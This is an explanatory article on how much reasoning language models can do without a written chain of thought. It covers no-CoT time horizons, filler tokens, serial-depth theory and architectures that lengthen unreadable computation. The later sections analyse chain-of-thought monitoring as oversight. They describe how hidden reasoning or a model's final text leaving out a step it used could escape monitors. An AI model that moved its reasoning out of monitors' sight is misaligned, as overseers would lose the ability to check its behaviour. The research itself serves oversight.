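Tables, heuristics and exact shortcuts all let a model answer questions that a person would work through in steps. Researchers can measure how far this goes by preventing a model from writing out its reasoning and checking which questions it still gets right. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models this way in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They used 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions, with prompts and output formats that kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

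Each model's no-CoT time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model solves half the time without writing a chain of thought. GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes.

### Fitting the horizon

The calculation needs a difficulty for every question, which Ward and colleagues defined as the average time a person takes to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. They used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest.

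As a second measure, they ran o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, eight times on each question and took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of difficulty. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, b sets how steeply it falls, and h is the horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. Suppose h is three minutes and b is 1. The model then solves 80% of 45-second questions, half of three-minute questions and 20% of 12-minute questions. The horizon is the midpoint of a gradual decline, so a model with a three-minute horizon still fails many easy questions and solves some much longer ones.

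| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% interval | Trend in 2028 | Trend in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | about 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days | 341–571 days | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

The intervals come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs. For human time, the calculation also allows for errors in the times. It treats the token counts as exact, which probably helps explain why the interval for tokens is narrower. The interval for human time runs from 1.4-fold to 4.5-fold growth per year.

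Horizons have grown faster on tasks where models can write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for such tasks in software, about half their own estimate for models working without written reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute this to developers having made most of their gains since then through written reasoning. The difference in growth rates is less certain than the central estimates suggest, because 182 days lies within the interval for their own estimate (167 to 691 days) and the two trends come from different sets of tasks.

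### An earlier figure from competition mathematics

In a similar measurement in December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the paper, put the no-CoT horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics at about 3.5 minutes. This is longer than the three minutes for GPT-5.5, which might suggest that the newer model, from another company, was slightly worse.

The two figures don't support that comparison. Greenblatt's questions all came from one field, while the later study averaged over many, and a model's horizon can differ a lot between fields. He also had a model estimate how long people would take. A trained competitor solves such problems much faster than most adults, so the estimate depends on which people it is for. If the estimated times are twice as long as they should be, the horizon is too, and that difference equals about a year of progress on Ward and colleagues' trend.

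### Minutes and tokens are not serial steps

A person with a calculator takes about twice as long to add 64 numbers as to add 32, but a network that adds them in pairs needs only six rounds instead of five. On tasks like this, a time horizon that doubles every year would require one extra round a year. The trend is therefore compatible with the slow growth in depth that Sheffield and colleagues found across models.

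Some tasks need no extra depth as they get longer. Someone looking for the one misspelled name in a list reads the names in turn, but attention and the MLPs can process them all in parallel. Recall has a similar effect, since a student may need five minutes to derive a result that a model has stored from its training text. Heuristics also raise the horizon, because a rule that correctly answers 60% of a benchmark's ten-minute questions passes the 50% mark for questions of that length.

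The token count doesn't measure serial steps either. It can be too high because a reasoning model restates the question, checks its work and handles independent parts one after another. Taking the shortest successful attempt out of eight removes some of these extra tokens, but it does not find the shortest possible derivation. The count can also be too low, because each token comes from a full forward pass, which can perform several dependent operations. The figure of 1,500 tokens therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the serial depth of the questions GPT-5.5 can answer.

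Ward and colleagues concede that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, but argue that enough of them require heavy reasoning to make the overall figure a good though imperfect measure of it. Their breakdown by subject gives this some support. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects, so the growth did not come only from those that test knowledge.

But that breakdown of horizon growth doesn't show how models reach their answers within a subject. Stored results and partial rules help in mathematics and coding too. A stricter test would use only facts the model already has and vary how many it must chain together.

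### Chained factual lookups

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models on questions such as naming the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, which requires first finding the capital, Chandigarh. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 got 61% of these questions right and Kimi K2 got 69%. The models did much worse at adding two numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, scoring 21% and 27%. A person who knows that these numbers are 74 and 6 can add them in a few seconds, so the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to do in a forward pass.

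Models often fail two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately. According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model may find the linking fact, here the capital, Chandigarh, but not use it in its higher layers. One explanation is that a model stores facts in particular layers. If it first finds "Chandigarh" in layer 20, after the layers that supply facts about cities, it cannot do the second lookup in the same pass.

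Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this explanation. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of wrong answers. The middle layers could then process the vector again with the linking fact already in it. Two lookups need very little depth in principle, so these failures depend more on where training put the facts than on the total number of layers.

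The doubling method for following links is also harder to apply here, because the links are in the weights and the network would have to retrieve facts about many possible cities in advance. When the links are in the prompt, every position can look up its own next link before the network has computed which ones matter.

A model can also answer correctly without making the lookups in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes cases in which models can recall facts from later steps directly, without working through the layers one step at a time. The model may also have stored the combined answer, though this becomes less plausible with each added step because there are more answers to store. With a million people, places and things and 100 relations for each, there are 100 million single facts, 10 billion two-step questions and a trillion three-step questions.

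Three-step questions are therefore better evidence of serial work than two-step ones. According to Brauer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of Greenblatt's three-step questions correctly without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 34% when Greenblatt added 300 counting tokens, which contained no information about the question.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, are placed between the question and the answer. The sequence is the same for every question, so it can't contain any written steps. Greenblatt found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

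Brauer and colleagues found gains on all four of their tasks. The table gives accuracy without filler and with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a looked-up name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 72% to 82% on multiplication and from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 improved by 7 points on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic, and GLM-5 did not clearly improve on either.

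Earlier models had shown no such benefit. Brauer and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots and found no gain, and Pfau and colleagues found that small transformers could use filler only after special training.

### What extra positions add

Each filler token adds a position with its own attention and MLP computations in every layer. The network can use these positions to store and combine information in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

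Under Sheffield and colleagues' formula, adding 300 filler tokens to a 100-token prompt raises the estimated serial depth by only about 3%, from 2,592 to 2,664, for a model with 36 layers and vectors of length 4,096. The depth increases because attention has more numbers to add up.

A written step can carry a result from the last layer back to the first, but a fixed filler token can't, because it is the same whatever the last layer computed. This also applies when the model writes the filler itself, as long as it always writes the same sequence.

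*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) determines what such blank tokens, or padding, can add in theory. If the number of padding tokens can grow polynomially with the input length n, fixed-depth transformers recognize exactly the languages in FO-uniform TC0 (Theorem 1). "FO-uniform" means that simple logical rules describe the circuits for all input lengths.

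Researchers knew that padded transformers could not solve problems outside TC0, but not whether they could solve every problem in it. Without padding, attention compares at most about n² pairs of positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* explains that some TC0 circuits do more parallel work than this, so it is unclear how a transformer could do the same work.

The proof uses padding tokens as storage space. To decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to 100, the network can use n³ padding tokens, one for each choice of three places in the list. Each token fetches its three numbers and checks their sum. The network averages the results over all the padding tokens, and an average above zero means at least one choice works. A list of 10 numbers needs 1,000 padding tokens and a list of 100 needs a million, but the number of layers stays the same.

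Merrill and Sabharwal generalize this to logical formulas with k variables, using n^k padding tokens. Each token stands for one choice of values for the variables, and each layer evaluates one level of the formula. Adding a majority quantifier, which is true when a majority of choices satisfy a condition, lets these formulas express every problem in FO-uniform TC0.

The theorem assumes the same idealized hard attention as the logarithmic-depth network, and numerical precision that grows with log n. But *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* proves nearly the same result for soft attention and for different widths. Precision matters more than attention type or width, because transformers with a constant number of bits per number stay within AC0 even with padding.

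If TC0 is smaller than NC1, therefore, no polynomial amount of padding lets a fixed-depth transformer solve the hardest state-tracking tasks, such as tracking the five cups, at every length. Repeating layers can, because it increases depth, while padding increases only width. Merrill and Sabharwal's Theorem 3 states that, for any d of at least 1, padded transformers whose depth grows in proportion to (log n)^d recognize exactly L-uniform TC^d, the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and the same growth in depth can solve. (L-uniform means that a program with very little memory can generate the circuits.)

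Extra width can still matter within TC0. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers that learned parity with filler tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them. A one-layer transformer that computes parity by counting needs an MLP that grows with input length, and the filler tokens may have substituted for that larger MLP.

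### Does this explain the gains?

Filler seems to affect DeepSeek V3 much as extra width does in the theory. Brauer and colleagues converted vectors from each layer into the tokens they most resembled, which let them follow the intermediate values in a chain of equations. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

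For sums of two facts, the first fact was clearest in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In wrong answers, both facts were present but the sum was missing, so the model had failed at the addition.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the filler positions contain. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored attention data for 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and became the output in 13% of cases. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the filler positions must attend to the question to be useful.

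Filler helped most on chains of equations, even though each step depends on the one before. These chains have only a few steps, and the model sometimes completed them in one pass without filler, so it had enough layers. The extra positions could have made it more reliable, for instance by helping it find the right equations and keep their values separate.

This explanation doesn't fit every result. In one case, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when they blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so those positions could not have been processing the question. Filler also changes where the answer sits in the text and how the model distributes its attention, and some filler sequences changed the model's answer format.

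Extra parallel work is a plausible explanation for Opus 4.5's rise from 45% to 51%, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the model's weights are not public. The theorem describes what ideal weights could do as inputs grow, so it doesn't predict a gain of any particular size.

If a row of dots can raise a model's score by several points, the three-minute horizon depends partly on the prompt. Ward and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on reasoning without written steps, because reasoning models aren't usually forced to answer immediately and better prompts might improve their performance.

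### After GPT-5.5

Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest that progress can be abrupt. Without filler or written reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the nested arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. The researchers ran both models through commercial services whose settings they could not fully control, so the comparison is rough.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may have made another large jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the set of tasks Astra can do with reasoning switched off is "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models. This includes tasks where the model must give a number immediately, so it can't move its reasoning into the rest of the answer. The card also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the no-CoT horizon may have grown about tenfold.

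A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which would take about 3.4 years at Ward and colleagues' central rate and 1.5 years at the fast end of their interval. GPT-5.5 and Astra came out less than a year apart. OpenAI only suggests the factor of ten and does not say which earlier model it refers to. If that model is GPT-5.5 and the factor carries over to the same kinds of task, Astra's horizon would be about half an hour, which is above the trend's figure for 2030.

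Extra serial depth could be part of the reason. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has begun to use "recurrent depth", in which a model runs some of its layers more than once. But the company's chief scientist says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The effect could still be large despite that limit. When a network can combine steps in pairs, a chain ten times as long takes only 3.3 more rounds, or about 13 more layers at four layers per round. Better training could also produce the whole gain without added depth, through more stored knowledge, better heuristics or more reliable parallel work. Separating these causes would take tests that keep the required knowledge fixed and increase only the number of dependent steps. Outside researchers may have difficulty running such tests on Astra, because OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer the model with reasoning switched off.

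## Must hard reasoning be written out?

One way to oversee a language model is to have an automated monitor read its chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect that it often will. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though further training could weaken this habit. On hard tasks they may have to, because the work doesn't fit into a single forward pass.

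### The argument in four premises

The claim that models have no choice rests on four premises:

1. A forward pass has a limited serial depth.
2. Sufficiently hard tasks need more serial depth than that.
3. In a transformer, the extra steps can only run through written tokens.
4. People can understand those tokens.

If all four are true, then on sufficiently hard tasks at least part of the reasoning appears in text that people can follow. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property. They compare the chain of thought to working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for later use.

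The premise about written tokens follows from the network's layout. Information can move up to a higher layer or across to a later position, but only the chosen token gets from the last layer back to the first. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma 3 model in the depth calculations below, picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token can carry at most 18 bits back to the first layer, while the vector it replaces has 1,152 numbers. Eighteen bits can record a conclusion but leave little room for the reasons behind it.

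In its strongest form, the argument's conclusion is only that part of a long enough chain of reasoning must pass through the text. This allows for shortcuts, because a task counts as hard only if even the best method available to the network needs many serial steps. The best examples are therefore long tasks that are new to the model, where each decision depends on earlier results and no stored answer or parallel method would work.

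Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees little. The written reasoning could be harmless while other important reasoning stays inside the network. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require hard reasoning, though they think those that involve planning ahead probably do.

### How to measure opaque serial depth

To make the argument precise, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah introduced opaque serial depth, the greatest serial depth a model can use between two points that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the model's computation as a circuit with two kinds of gate. One kind combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them. The other applies a function to a single number, and that function may consist of several smooth pieces. The depth of a network that computes the function f is then

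Depth(f) = the minimum, over all polynomial-size circuits that compute f, of the length of the longest path.

For a whole language model, the measure is the greatest depth between points marked as readable, such as the input and output tokens.

Finding the minimum is usually impossible in practice, because it is taken over every circuit that computes the same function. But any one of these circuits, including the network itself, gives an upper bound. The paper's small example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

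| Part | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The example also shows that an upper bound can be far above the true depth. With its weights fixed, this MLP maps one number to another, and a plot of its output against its input consists of a few straight pieces. The definition allows any such function as a single gate, so the true depth is 1, while the upper bound is 9.

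The same counting gives 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend only to a window of 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T each, where T is the number of tokens. Reading in the input and choosing the output add 48, which gives

4,370 + 8 log₂ T.

At the full length of about 32,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 15 and the total is 4,490 steps. Doubling the text would add only eight steps. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a total of 11,662 steps at its full length of 128,000 tokens.

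These figures are upper bounds on a model's capacity and don't measure what a task needs. They also don't mean that Gemma 3 1B can follow a chain of 4,490 deductions. The projections, scores and sums in a single lookup take up most of a layer, so 26 layers allow perhaps 26 lookups in a row.

Comparisons between designs need similar care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the bounds, with results about 28% above their hand calculations. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of many alternative MLPs for each token, are shallower than ordinary ones. The bound was 4,096 for their mixture-of-experts test model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, the test model has 28 layers to Gemma's 48. Its input was also shorter, at 512 tokens to Gemma's 128,000, though by their hand formula this explains only 128 steps of the difference.

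Later figures from the same program show the opposite pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose name indicates a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters, and only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, so it is unclear whether mixtures of experts are generally shallower.

### Which tasks need the extra depth?

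Whether a hard task needs more depth than a forward pass can supply depends on the task. The answer is different for each of shuffling cups, competition mathematics and planning under uncertainty.

For the five cups, the scan is an exact shortcut that requires some extra width, and trained networks needed only 24 layers for about 300 shuffles. So a network does not have to write out each step to follow a list of 100 shuffles, though a fixed number of layers probably can't handle lists of every length at any reasonable width.

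General-purpose models have had no such training on cups, but they are getting better at similar chains. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning on 37 benchmarks from the earlier study of no-CoT time horizons. Astra scored 100% on a lookup task with up to ten links, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Rohan Subramani likewise found Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that combine several facts, though still bad at some of them.

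Competition mathematics has no known general shortcut, but no theorem shows that it needs great depth either, because it isn't a single problem with inputs of growing length. Checking a finished solution takes little depth, since a network can compare every line with the earlier ones in parallel. Finding the solution is a search, and a wide enough network could explore many routes at once, so the main obstacle to a shortcut would be the size of the network.

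Measured performance has risen quickly. Without written steps, Astra solved 77% of 897 competition problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score by about 12 points. This fixed filler adds almost no serial depth, so Astra probably hadn't failed those extra problems for lack of serial steps. A wrong immediate answer is therefore weak evidence that a problem needs more depth.

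The same researchers estimated Astra's overall no-CoT horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour. To get this range, they added ten hypothetical benchmarks of long tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. Without those benchmarks, the estimate is 2.5 hours with an enormous margin of error. Some readers of the post rejected the assumption, and one suggested concluding only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

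Planning in a Markov decision process is the best candidate for a task that needs many serial steps. The planner knows the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state, and has to choose actions over T steps. The standard method works backwards from the end:

V_t(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) ].

Here V_t(s) is the best total reward the planner can expect from step t onwards, starting in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Each round uses the values from the round before, so T steps take T rounds.

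If the result of every action were certain, the doubling rule for graph connectivity would provide a shortcut here too, because the best eight-step route between two states consists of two best four-step routes that meet at some midpoint. When results depend on chance, the planner can't fix a route in advance, and a combined description of many steps has to cover every rule for reacting to what happens. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 such rules for one step and about 10¹⁵⁰ for 50 steps.

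The general planning problem is P-complete, so a shortcut of polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size exists only if NC = P. An approximate plan can require much less sequential computation. If each step of delay makes a reward count 10% less, 44 rounds reduce the error in the values to 1% of its initial size, however many states there are. If each step makes it count only 1% less, the same accuracy takes 459 rounds. Work on the serial scaling hypothesis showed that for some other decision problems, even computing an approximate answer is inherently serial.

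This kind of planning has the best theoretical case for needing many serial steps, but none of the 37 benchmarks tests it directly. The closest are chess puzzles, where Astra scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 34%, and the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving coloured balls between pegs, where they scored 70% and 37%. But each move in the Tower of London has only one possible result, so the doubling rule applies. The classic three-ball version also has only 36 arrangements, so a table of all 1,296 pairs of start and goal would cover it. In chess, a model can recognize familiar patterns instead of calculating.

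### The objection from exact shortcuts

Many processes that look serial have exact parallel solutions, so a model may be able to carry them out without writing down the steps. A defender of the argument can reply that this changes only which tasks count as hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth as a minimum over circuits, so their definition already accounts for shortcuts of polynomial size. By that definition, tracking cups through a hundred shuffles is not a good example of reasoning that a model must write out.

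The reply is correct, but it narrows the argument to fewer tasks and makes the boundary very sensitive to depth. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for finite automata, 36 layers are enough for 128 inputs, and 72 layers are enough for 65,536. On a task with no shortcut, where every step takes a layer, doubling the depth only raises the limit from 36 steps to 72. A modest increase in depth could therefore remove the need for writing on very long tasks that have shortcuts while hardly affecting tasks that don't.

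Defenders can also point out that, in experiments with small networks, training often fails to find shortcuts, and the ones it finds tend to break on longer inputs. But this is a limit of current training rather than of the architecture. P-complete problems give defenders a stronger argument. Unless NC = P, a shallow network can't solve these problems exactly at every length without exponential or similar growth in width, so long enough inputs require more sequential steps than its layers provide.

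Because opaque serial depth is defined as a minimum, it can understate how much unreadable work a network does. Suppose a network followed a thousand shuffles one at a time in hidden steps that nobody could read. Its opaque serial depth would still be low, because a shallow circuit gives the same answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that their size limit may not exclude every unreasonable circuit, so they would leave some cases to expert judgement.

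### The objection from tables and heuristics

A model can also avoid writing out its reasoning if it has the answer, or a good guess, without computing it step by step. This objection is harder to answer because it applies even to tasks without neat structure.

A full lookup table is not a practical way to avoid writing out reasoning, because it grows exponentially with the length of the input. But a model needs entries only for the cases that come up, which may be a tiny share of all possible cases. Heuristics also need to work only on those cases. They tend to fail on unusual inputs, which matters a great deal if a task has to succeed every time but much less if it only has to succeed often.

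Long tasks offer some protection, because errors compound. If a plan consists of 50 dependent decisions and a quick rule gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole plan is right only about 8% of the time. Writing out the steps gives a model the chance to notice and correct a mistake before going on.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-2 somewhat weaken another argument for the need to write reasoning out, that a model can't have stored the answer to a problem unlike any in its training. The benchmark consists of grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 1% of them and Astra solved 55%. Astra may have trained on many similar puzzles, but it still had to find the right rule for each one in its layers.

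Other puzzles remain difficult for Astra, which solved only 31% of Sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, in which the numbers in a grid also have to satisfy sums and products. In both, filling one square restricts the others, so a solver often has to work through a chain of consequences. Limited depth would explain the low scores, though a lack of good rules for these puzzles could also explain them.

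P-completeness concerns the worst case, so it is less help in ruling out heuristics than in ruling out exact shortcuts. A planner could do well in ordinary situations and badly in contrived ones without contradicting any theorem about planning. Showing that a model must write out its reasoning on a particular task requires evidence that typical cases of that task are hard for shallow networks. He and colleagues have such a result for random shuffles, under a standard conjecture, but there is none for the kinds of planning that worry Korbak and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues expect the externalized reasoning property to cover fewer tasks as models do more complex reasoning in their layers.

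### Designs with longer hidden paths

The premise that a forward pass has limited depth holds for standard transformers, but developers can change the design. The table shows how the longest unreadable path grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the vector length D. The formulas come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, except the one for the looped design, which follows from work by Sheffield and colleagues.

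| Design | Growth of the longest unreadable path |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Looped transformer that repeats its whole stack k times | k · L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers that pass a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) · log D |
| Hidden chain of thought with C steps | C · L · (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts from one query to the next | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

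Among the designs with a limit, a hidden chain of thought makes the biggest difference. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its last vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. This removes the 18-bit bottleneck, and a thousand such steps make the unreadable path a thousand times as long. Sheffield and colleagues count a depth of at most 17,000 for any openly available model that reasons in text, so even a small model with a long hidden chain would far exceed all of them.

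Recurrence doesn't always add much serial power. In Mamba, a recurrent design, each layer passes a state to the next token, but the updates can be combined in pairs. An equivalent circuit is therefore only moderately deeper than a transformer, and Sheffield and colleagues use that circuit's depth even if the software runs the updates in order. Here an exact shortcut supports the case for oversight, because it shows that the hidden steps add little serial power.

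Looped transformers lie in between, and Fortune explains that they write nothing down between passes through the repeated block. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays a claim by The Information, a technology news site, that Astra uses this kind of approach. The repetition happens within the processing of each token and carries no state from one token to the next. Mozer and colleagues point out that such a model still can't track a changing state indefinitely, because each new state has to sit higher in the stack than the last.

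Observers disagree about how much this matters. Sebastian Raschka, a writer on language model design, notes that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops. Sheffield and colleagues are more concerned, because even doubling depth would equal years of growth at the usual pace. They also note that OpenAI describes Astra's chain of thought in its documents as much harder to monitor than earlier models'. The cause is unclear, but they think greater depth could be a significant factor.

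### DiffusionGemma

For some designs, the depth depends almost entirely on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, starting with random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes likely tokens.

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth for a text of 256,000 tokens. If people can't read what passes between rounds, the path runs through all 48 rounds and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the path ends after each round and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. In normal use the model stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher bound would be about a third as large.

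To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers restricted the vectors to the few tokens with a probability above 3%. This did not lower the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position. Most of what passed between rounds was therefore human-readable guesses about the answer.

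Readable guesses don't necessarily reveal the method, though. DiffusionGemma was asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasoning. It first wrote 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text omitted a step the model had used.

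DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its output. This may be partly because long answers span many blocks, which the model writes in order like any other language model. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, since its vectors are not text and did not start out with human meanings. They also expect methods for interpreting such vectors to work less well on larger models. The two groups disagree about whether people can read the intermediate states, but not about how many steps the model takes.

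### Whether people can understand the text

The same question arises for ordinary written reasoning. Models learn to write by imitating people, so by default their words mean roughly what a human reader would take them to mean. Later training that rewards only correct answers does less to preserve that meaning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a large increase in such training could make the text harder to understand. Researchers can check for this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another test replaces the text with a paraphrase and measures whether the model still does as well, which it should if it relies only on the ordinary meaning. A theorem about depth can prove that information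 must pass through the tokens, but it can't establish what the tokens mean.
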